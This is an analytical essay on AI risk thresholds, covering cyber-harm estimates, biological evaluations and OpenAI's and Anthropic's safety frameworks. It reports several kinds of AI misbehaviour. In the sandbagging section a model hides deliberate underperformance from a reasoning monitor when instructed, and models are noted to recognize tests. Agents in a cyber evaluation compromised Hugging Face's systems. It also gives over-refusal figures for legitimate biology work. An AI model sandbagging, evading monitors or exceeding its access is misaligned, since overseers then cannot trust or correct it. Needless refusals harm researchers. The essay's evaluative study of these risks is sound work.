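One example is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment. Without AI, the calculation assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, is assumed to add 10 percent more attempts, or 5,000. The assumed success rate for these is 60 percent, because the model completed 6 of 10 runs of a simulated intrusion. The added harm is therefore 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

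The calculation leaves the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts at 50 percent. If existing criminals also used the model and succeeded 60 percent of the time, the added harm would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

Repeating the exercise for every pathway gives the following figures for a model offered through a public API, an online service that customers connect to their own software.

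| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft by phishing | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malicious software | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
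| Ransomware, large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four rarer, more sophisticated types | About 160 | 0.1–1% | $50 million–$10 billion | $0.25 billion |

The total is $67.9 billion a year. Almost three quarters of it comes from common, fairly unsophisticated crimes, and hardly any from attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would lead less skilled people to attempt the most sophisticated attacks and that nearly all of these people would fail.

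The release factor is 1 for a public API. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, doubles the harm to $135.8 billion, because users can then remove the safeguards. Filtering dangerous requests reduces the harm to $39.3 billion. Restricting the model to customers whose identity the developer has checked reduces it to $0.32 billion, and keeping the model inside the company brings the harm close to zero.

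Turning these sums into a threshold requires a limit. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion, a figure that California law uses in defining catastrophic risk. Dividing this by $67.9 billion shows that a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public API would give them. This is a target for auditors to check, and nobody has shown that an existing system of identity checks and monitoring meets it.

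The comparison with California's figure is loose because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is the total for millions of mostly small crimes over a year. A model could exceed the $1 billion limit in this calculation without causing any event that meets the law's definition of a catastrophe.

### How much of the calculation is guesswork

Very little of the calculation comes from measurement. The ten pathways' total of $500 billion a year without AI comes from an estimate of global cyber crime by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, whose 90 percent range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. The access target is about 7 percent if the total is $100 billion and 0.7 percent if it is $1 trillion.

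Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves, including the number of extra attempts, most of the success rates and the effect of each type of release. They also chose amounts for the pathways that would add up to the $500 billion total. The large share attributed to common crimes therefore results from their choices, as they acknowledge, and is not new evidence about crime.

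The 60 percent success rate comes from a test on a simulated network that nobody was defending. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied separate estimates for each phase of an attack on a large company, they got a success rate of 8.4 percent. They do not resolve this sevenfold discrepancy. At 8.4 percent, ransomware against large companies would add about $1.7 billion a year, not $12 billion.

Because of these problems, they firmly claim only that releasing a model like Mythos Preview through a public API would exceed the $1 billion limit for any cost of cyber crime in the range. If every other input stayed the same, the number of extra attacks would have to be about 68 times smaller for the total to fall below $1 billion. But they tested the claim only against changes in the overall cost of cyber crime, and no one has measured how many extra attacks a model causes.

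The result also depends on how much AI helps defenders, which the main calculation sets at zero. Anterola and colleagues recalculate the total supposing that AI defences prevent some of the added harm from the four most common types of attack. Preventing a quarter of that harm lowers the total to $55.5 billion, half to $43.1 billion and three quarters to $30.7 billion. Preventing all of it would still leave about $18 billion, mostly from attacks on large companies.

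This test understates what defenders might achieve because it counts only their ability to cancel the attacks that AI has added. AI that finds and repairs flaws could also reduce existing crime. A fall of about 14 percent in the original $500 billion would outweigh the entire $67.9 billion. We can therefore use the calculation to support a claim about gross harm, but not to show that releasing the model would make the world less safe overall.

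### Why biology yields no number

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but they cannot fill in its values. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such a project succeeds from start to finish, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Security researchers can check a poor estimate of cyber crime against breach reports and years of recorded flaws, but no comparable records exist for biological attacks.

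A biological attack also has several stages, from planning and obtaining materials to producing and delivering the weapon. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose a group has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack correctly and a one-in-a-million chance of completing the rest. A model that made its planning perfect would double its chance of success, but only from one in two million to one in a million. Language models have so far helped most with the stages that depend on information, while practical skill and physical materials remain the main obstacles.

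This offers little reassurance, because an attacker who fails by one route may succeed by another. If two independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19 percent. A calculation that allows for only one route therefore overstates the difficulty of the whole project. The practical obstacles are also shrinking as laboratories automate their work and AI systems begin to guide people through experiments.

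Existing tests do not provide the missing numbers. Question benchmarks mostly cover the earlier stages, and models have reached the top of the scale on some benchmarks. Anthropic's trials with experts come closer to covering a whole project. Claude Opus 4 raised people's scores by a factor of 1.82 in these trials and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while evaluators judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences could be due to chance. Models may also detect that they are being tested and perform below their ability. No biological test combines coverage of the whole process, room to measure stronger models and the trust of several companies.

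Anterola and colleagues describe a threshold that cannot be applied to any model until someone collects the expert estimates it requires. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage, and a computer would combine these estimates, including their uncertainty. A model would cross the threshold if it raised the overall chance by an agreed multiple, such as two, and if the improvement came from the practical stages. The second condition matters because a model can double the overall chance while leaving it tiny, as the planning example shows.

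### A floor from a simulated intrusion

For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that testers could use now. It relies on The Last Ones, a simulation built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and no one tries to stop it.

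A model would cross the floor if it completed all 32 steps in any run, and the developer would then have to add stronger safeguards. Every model would get the same software tools and the same budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The budget has to be fixed because models get further with more tokens, so one that fails every run at 100 million might succeed with a larger budget.

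This rule is attractive because it is simple. No model completed the simulation before 2026, so the first completion marked a real change in ability. A company would also find "any" harder to dispute than "more than 5 percent". Anterola and colleagues also propose higher levels for models that discover flaws on their own or break into well-defended networks without help.

They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the standard method they name, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the requirement adds nothing. One completion in ten runs, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25 percent. Luck can also favour the developer. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing all ten runs, so the result depends heavily on the number of runs.

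The floor also depends less on the $67.9 billion than one might expect. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulation would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, about 50 times the $1 billion limit. A threshold derived strictly from expected harm would therefore have to apply to much weaker models. Anterola and colleagues say that revising the dollar figures would not change the floor. In practice it is a capability threshold, justified by a sudden improvement in what models can do. The step that Koessler and colleagues hoped for, deriving a capability level from an acceptable level of risk, is still missing.

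### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026

Two releases in April 2026 show why a common floor might be useful. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulation in 2 of 10 runs. OpenAI classified it as High in cyber capability under its written threshold, added safeguards, and started a program to give trusted users more access. Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 6 of 10 runs, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Under the proposed floor, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

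The comparison of 6 with 2 mixes results from different rounds of testing, and the gap between the two models was smaller at the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* attributes the 6 completions to a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received after its first round of testing. The version it tested in April completed 3 of 10 runs, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be chance. In the later post, AISI scores GPT-5.5 at 3 out of 10.

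Both models completed the simulation at least once in every round, so the contrast between the companies' rules does not depend on the exact scores. Anthropic may still have taken precautions without a written threshold, but outsiders had no published commitment against which to judge whether those precautions were enough.

By the end of 2026, the proposed floor no longer separated the strongest models from one another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation with stronger security and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A regulator could use a simulation like this for the higher levels of the scheme but would need to keep building new ones.

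Models with downloadable weights raise a different problem, because once people have downloaded a model, nobody can reduce their access to 1.5 percent. In July 2026 AISI estimated that these models trailed the strongest closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model, whose developer published the weights in November, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulations. A developer that meets the target for its own model may therefore delay the harm by only a few months, although defenders can use that time to repair their systems.

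### If-then rules for biological tools

Governments can prepare for biological risks even without a numerical threshold. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for RAND by Lee and five co-authors (2026), proposes an "if-then" scheme in which policymakers choose a response in advance and carry it out if a tool gains a specified hazardous capability. The scheme also includes steps they can take before then. It covers specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict or design proteins. Anterola and colleagues note that these tools affect the design of the biological agent itself, whereas general language models mainly make information easier to get. Lee and the co-authors argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in AI-enabled biological tools.

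A rule of this kind might require a developer to verify its users' identities once its tool passed a certain test. The government would need only a test for the capability and a response it was ready to carry out. It would not need to know how many people might attempt an attack, how often they would succeed or how many would die. This is probably part of why the idea appeals to specialists. At a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, participants strongly supported if-then frameworks and wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable signs of risk.

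The if-then scheme and the harmonization paper have complementary weaknesses. Anterola and colleagues make every assumption about harm explicit, so critics can alter an input and see how the result changes, but the paper has no inputs for biology. Officials can act without those inputs under an if-then rule, but they still judge risk when they decide which capability deserves which response. If they never write down an estimate, others will find it hard to tell whether a rule is too strict, too lenient or aimed at the wrong tool.

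## Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold

An if-then rule, like any capability threshold, takes effect only when someone decides that a model has met its condition. Testers can rarely observe that condition directly. OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, concerns whether a novice could create a known biological threat with the model's help, and nobody can safely run that experiment. OpenAI instead assumes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it asks the model why experiments went wrong. It compares the model's score with an "indicative threshold", usually a score that about four in five human experts fail to beat. The company then has to judge whether a model with a high score could give a novice enough help to create such a threat.

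That inference can be wrong for several reasons. Getting materials may be a bigger obstacle than lack of skill, or a novice may not know which question to ask. Testers may also fail to draw out a model's best performance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its test results as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities that the testers missed.

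### Two kinds of error

A developer can clear a model that really is hazardous, or restrict one that is harmless. How sure it should be before restricting a model depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose p is the probability that the model has the hazardous capability, M is the cost of missing it, and R is the cost of restricting a model that lacks it. Restricting the model is the better choice when:

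p × M > (1 − p) × R, which is the same as p > R / (R + M)

If missing a hazardous capability would do 99 times as much harm as a needless restriction, the developer should restrict any model with more than a 1 percent chance of having the capability. If it would do only four times as much harm, the figure rises to 20 percent. A developer can therefore have good reason to restrict a model it thinks is probably harmless. This reasoning supports precautionary classification, which means treating a model as over a threshold because the tests cannot rule it out.

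Needless restrictions still hinder legitimate research. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 16 combinations of model and software were given 61 routine analyses adapted from published research. They refused between 7 and 74 percent of this work, and many refused it about as often as tasks that concealed a hazard, or more often. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Stephen Turner (2026) reports that he asked AI agents to check his facts while writing a review of biosecurity tests. Nearly every model he tried refused, so he did the checking himself.

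### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for earlier models. It had designed ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, counted ten biological evaluations of Opus 4, more than any other developer had reported for a model. According to Anthropic's *System card*, the evaluations included questions about virology and weapons, longer virology tasks, red-teaming by experts, and a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon.

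The trial shows how hard it was for outsiders to follow the reasoning. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and Anthropic had decided that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. As Ho and Berg point out, that would require an average of 125 percent. If the scale stopped at 100, no model could have reached the threshold. Anthropic did not publish the scoring rubric or say how high the scale went.

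Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without concluding that the model had the hazardous capability. It said models' knowledge and abilities had improved to the point where "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", and called the safeguards precautionary and provisional. It released Claude Sonnet 4, which the same system card covers, under the less demanding ASL-2.

Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, although they did not find strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. These conclusions are consistent because the tests showed that the danger was plausible, and under the formula above a plausible danger can be enough to justify the decision if the harm would be very large.

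### OpenAI's High rating in biology

OpenAI reached a similar position that summer. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, it set out plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It treated new models as High in biology, starting with ChatGPT agent in July, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that they could help a novice cause severe harm.

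OpenAI was still reasoning this way when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Four tests informed the High rating. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a raw score can understate a model's ability. The company therefore also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as correct.

| Test | Questions | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
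|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people rarely write down | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it should be "precautionarily treated as High". But it passed three only with an adjustment for refusals. Without that adjustment, it falls well short on tacit knowledge and passes two. OpenAI is also considering retiring the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures because they may no longer distinguish between models. Without those two tests, Astra has one pass and one fail.

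The thresholds themselves are rough. Only 12 experts took the test on unpublished procedures, so the 80th-percentile threshold depends on the scores of the best two or three people. The High rating is therefore a judgment about mixed evidence, though not an unreasonable one, since Astra beat the virology threshold by a wide margin however OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI acknowledged that laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion.

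The summary of findings in the same system card omits the word "precautionarily" and states that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology. The summary for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, states that the model meets the High threshold. Anyone who read only the summaries would think that OpenAI had demonstrated the capability.

OpenAI concluded, however, that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical, the level that concerns novel threats and models that work without human help. It based this conclusion on a separate set of four prediction tasks, which drew largely on unpublished experiments. One task was to forecast how small changes to a protein would affect its function. Astra's best score on that task was 0.40, against an indicative threshold of 0.60, and it also missed the other three thresholds. OpenAI had set three of the four thresholds with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts,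 and it called all of them preliminary.

One of the older tests that OpenAI was retiring contained an unintended hint. The model had to pick out the working proteins from sets of five, without being told that each set contained exactly one. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true". Astra itself scored zero.

### What a high benchmark score is worth

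A benchmark is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers in June 2025 and found that benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three public benchmarks that developers used most were already largely saturated. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialties.

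AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned, based on the virology results alone, that public AI systems risked turning amateurs into capable threat actors. Ho and Berg gave the virology test more weight than the others because it covers practical problems that an attacker might meet, but they drew more cautious conclusions. They argued that a low score on a biological benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out much of real work. One popular benchmark, for instance, tests whether a model can find artificial errors inserted into published procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct procedure.

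Newer tests of everyday laboratory work support this caution. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents everything the scientists knew at the time, and asked them what to do next. It graded the answers against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent, though both are among the models that far outscore virologists on written questions. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The grading may be a little harsh, since a laboratory's actual choice is not always the only good one.

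OpenAI has acknowledged the same gap. In November 2026, its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks, partly because tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may not capture how ambiguous ordinary results are.

Turner, who has worked in and around biodefense for about 15 years, focused his review on the gap between test scores and real-world risk. A test score doesn't provide any of the numbers that Anterola and colleagues lacked for biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), an earlier and more sceptical review, called for more precise accounts of how a model would lead to physical harm, and for realistic experiments with proper controls. It warned policymakers against requiring tests that lack this rigor.

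OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, includes several attempts to get closer to real research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes four of them:

- Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it.
- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent new computational methods for biology. OpenAI grades how accurate a method is separately from how original it is.
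- A simulation by Sequitur Research asks the model to run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms without further guidance. The model has to design the experiment, operate instruments and recover from mistakes.
- Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to draw ideas for novel threats from a version of the model without biological safeguards, using simple, open-ended prompts. They judged that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways.

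These exercises measure abilities that a multiple-choice test cannot, but so far they do little to settle how to classify a model. OpenAI calls the first three exploratory and has not yet decided what result from the simulated laboratory would be concerning. The experts' verdict is the most direct evidence about novel threats, but it comes from only two people. Their prompts also imitated an attacker without specialized knowledge, so the verdict is less reassuring about the expert user in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

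SecureBio tested the same model independently. It scored about 61 percent on the virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than earlier models on two other knowledge benchmarks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes" and no distinct step up in biological capability. However, SecureBio found that safeguards had weakened sharply in an early version of the model. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, that version refused only 2.1 percent of requests for help with evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, while previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI corrected this before release.

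### Why trials with people have not settled the matter

A trial that gives a model to some people and not to others measures what people manage to do, so it should answer questions that benchmarks leave open. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices gained no clear benefit from models in the laboratory, but in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, they gained a large benefit on computer-based problems.

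The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because only nine people completed the core tasks. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true difference in success rates anywhere from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the group with models. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate.

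Small gains at each step can also be hard to detect in the final result. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a model raises a novice's chance of completing each one from 50 to 60 percent. The chance of completing all five rises from about 3 to about 8 percent. That increase would matter greatly to anyone worried about rare successes, but a trial with 150 people would probably miss it.

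Some of the disagreement also comes from the tasks. A benchmark question describes the problem completely, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it accurately. Laboratory work also takes manual skill. Ho and Berg note that many uplift trials, including Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, could not measure this because they relied on written work. They think sceptics somewhat overstate its importance, because virologists do not generally rank manual skill far above other obstacles. The hints in the LabBench study suggest that models may often be able to answer correctly but need someone to point them toward the right question, in which case they may help experts more than novices.

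According to Ho and Berg, laboratory trials may overstate uplift if the task is too simple or the organizers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. Trials may understate it if they end too soon, or if volunteers are less determined than someone planning an attack. They also take so long that developers have usually released stronger models before the results appear. Ho and Berg suggest running trials regularly, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release.

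### Astra and the Critical level for cyber security

Cyber security is different because testers can safely let a model attempt the dangerous task itself. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It cited expert assessments and several days of internal tests that indicated significant advances in programming and cyber security, but gave no scores.

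Immediately after the announcement, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. Its framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, a significant number of tasks were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running it.

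The finding about Astra caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking one of its cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm conclusion that Astra met the Critical threshold. By then it had much stronger evidence:

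- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because in one task Astra failed with the flaw it was given and then succeeded by recalling a different one from the past.
- OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had known about.
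- In-house experts gave Astra the task of breaking into a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after 12 more hours against the official release.
- Astra also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

An outside company, Irregular, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (those with every available protection), and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so whether Astra qualifies still depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be.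 A company that wanted to avoid the label could have cited Irregular's results. OpenAI's broader reading seems right to me only on the evidence of its own browser test, in which Astra got through the official release's normal protections.

Astra's Critical rating led OpenAI to place conditions on its release rather than withhold it. A limited set of organizations got access on September 3, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would follow within days. The general version could help with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but it blocked requests to create working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The advanced cyber capabilities would go first to an initial group of testers, then to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

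In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which left the rest for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky and monitored Astra for actions it took without authorization. The company warned that these checks could interrupt even long tasks with no direct connection to cyber security.

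### "Cannot rule out" as a rule of decision

Critics can object that precautionary classification makes a threshold unfalsifiable, because a developer can always imagine a better prompt or a more skilled user, so no test result would prove that a model is safe. The rating would then reflect the limits of the tests more than the abilities of the model. OpenAI's recent ratings partly support this objection. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, from the flagship to the fastest and cheapest, as High in both biology and cyber security, so the rating did not distinguish between them.

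Companies have nevertheless cleared some models under the rule. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards, and OpenAI decided that Astra was below Critical in biology. Each company had tests that the model could fail. The objection is strongest once the tests are saturated, because even a much weaker model would then pass them and no available result could justify removing the rating.

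A developer can state in advance what evidence would change its assessment of a model. OpenAI has named the right kind of evidence, laboratory studies with human participants, but has not said what result would be enough. It could, for example, commit to lowering the model's rating if a sufficiently large trial showed that the model was very unlikely to double novices' success rate. The trial by Hong and colleagues would not meet that standard.

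Even low scores may become less reassuring, because a model can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. These tests show that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to, but they don't show that it did so in its biological evaluations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried about sandbagging when GPT-6.2's scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. OpenAI had reported that the new model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

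The best reply to the charge of unfalsifiability is that waiting for proof would be worse. In biology, conclusive proof might come only from an attack, and even a good trial takes longer than the time between releases. Waiting risks an epidemic, which nobody can undo, to avoid a restriction that a developer could lift within days. With Astra, OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to "meets". Without the earlier finding, it would have spent those days working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

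This reply does not justify restricting a model whenever the danger is above zero. Under the formula above, the probability must exceed R / (R + M), so "cannot rule out" is a sensible rule only if it means that the remaining probability is too high for the harm at stake. Developers could make the rule much easier to check by publishing a rough range for that probability. They can also limit the harm from a mistaken rating by choosing narrow safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra wrongly refused about 2.2 percent of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A mistaken High rating does fairly little harm if scientists' experience matches those figures, but it would do a great deal at the refusal rates LatchBio found in the worst cases.

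The rule also puts the greatest burden on companies that test their models. In June 2025 Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. If "cannot rule out" applied to every developer, untested models would be the first to need precautions. In practice, a company that runs no tests has no results to explain, and its models get no rating unless someone else requires it to test.

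## Rewriting a threshold after models approach it

A company that tests its models can still avoid acting on the results by rewriting the threshold. Anthropic has changed its policy eight times since September 2023. OpenAI has replaced its framework once and is working on another rewrite. Some of these changes fixed rules that nobody could apply, while others loosened a commitment at about the time it was going to apply to a model. Outsiders struggle to tell the two apart, because a company often discovers that a threshold is badly worded only when a model gets close to it.

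### Anthropic's nine versions

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced tests named in advance with a general argument that a model is well below each threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programs; split the threshold for automated AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the list of people against whom Anthropic must protect its models' weights |
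| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again |

In version 2.2, Anthropic made a small change to its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the company had to guard against. In May 2025, the month it first released a model under ASL-3, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft.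 That is plausible, but the company relaxed the standard just as it had to start meeting it.

A change in version 3.0 looks more like an attempt to avoid a threshold that models were approaching, although it concerned AI research and not weapons. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

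Much of the analysis could continue without the threshold because Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its verdict.

Cyber attack got no such replacement. Version 2.2 had listed it as a capability under "active assessment", which put off choosing a threshold. Version 3.0 deleted the references to cyber attack and to nuclear and radiological weapons. GovAI found no explanation in the new policy and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic broke no commitment, since it had never set a cyber threshold, but it made the deletion shortly before releasing Mythos Preview, when a threshold would have mattered most. Version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold.

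Version 3.0 kept the idea of thresholds, and its largest change was to what follows from crossing one. Each threshold now has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another of what it recommends for the whole industry. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. Under the industry list, which is more demanding, a developer should make a strong argument that its model won't make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely. This would probably require enough security to stop a state from stealing the weights. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to commit to this level of security itself.

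Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its promise of stronger ones later. A reader who compared only the thresholds in the two versions would miss this change.

### The novel-weapons threshold, old and new

Anthropic has worded its threshold for the most advanced weapons three different ways within 14 months. The March 2025 version covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programs. In February 2026, Anthropic changed it to refer to threat actors such as expert-backed teams. Anthropic acknowledged in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that April that many models already met the threshold if one read it "at face value". It published the current wording in May.

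| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Can "significantly help" people make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, from design to deployment |
| Who receives it | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "A well-resourced team" |
| Potential harm | "Far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |
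| Baseline | None | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Many models could meet the old wording, because Anthropic had not specified how much help was significant or what to compare it with. A model that reads papers and corrects code will significantly help almost any team of scientists, including one with terrible aims.

The new wording is stricter about how much a model must help and looser about nearly everything else. A model that saves an expert team a year of work could meet the old threshold, but it would not meet the new one if the team still needs a world-leading specialist. If a model replaces the specialist but the weapon could do only as much harm as COVID-19, it would meet the new threshold and not the old one, which required far greater harm.

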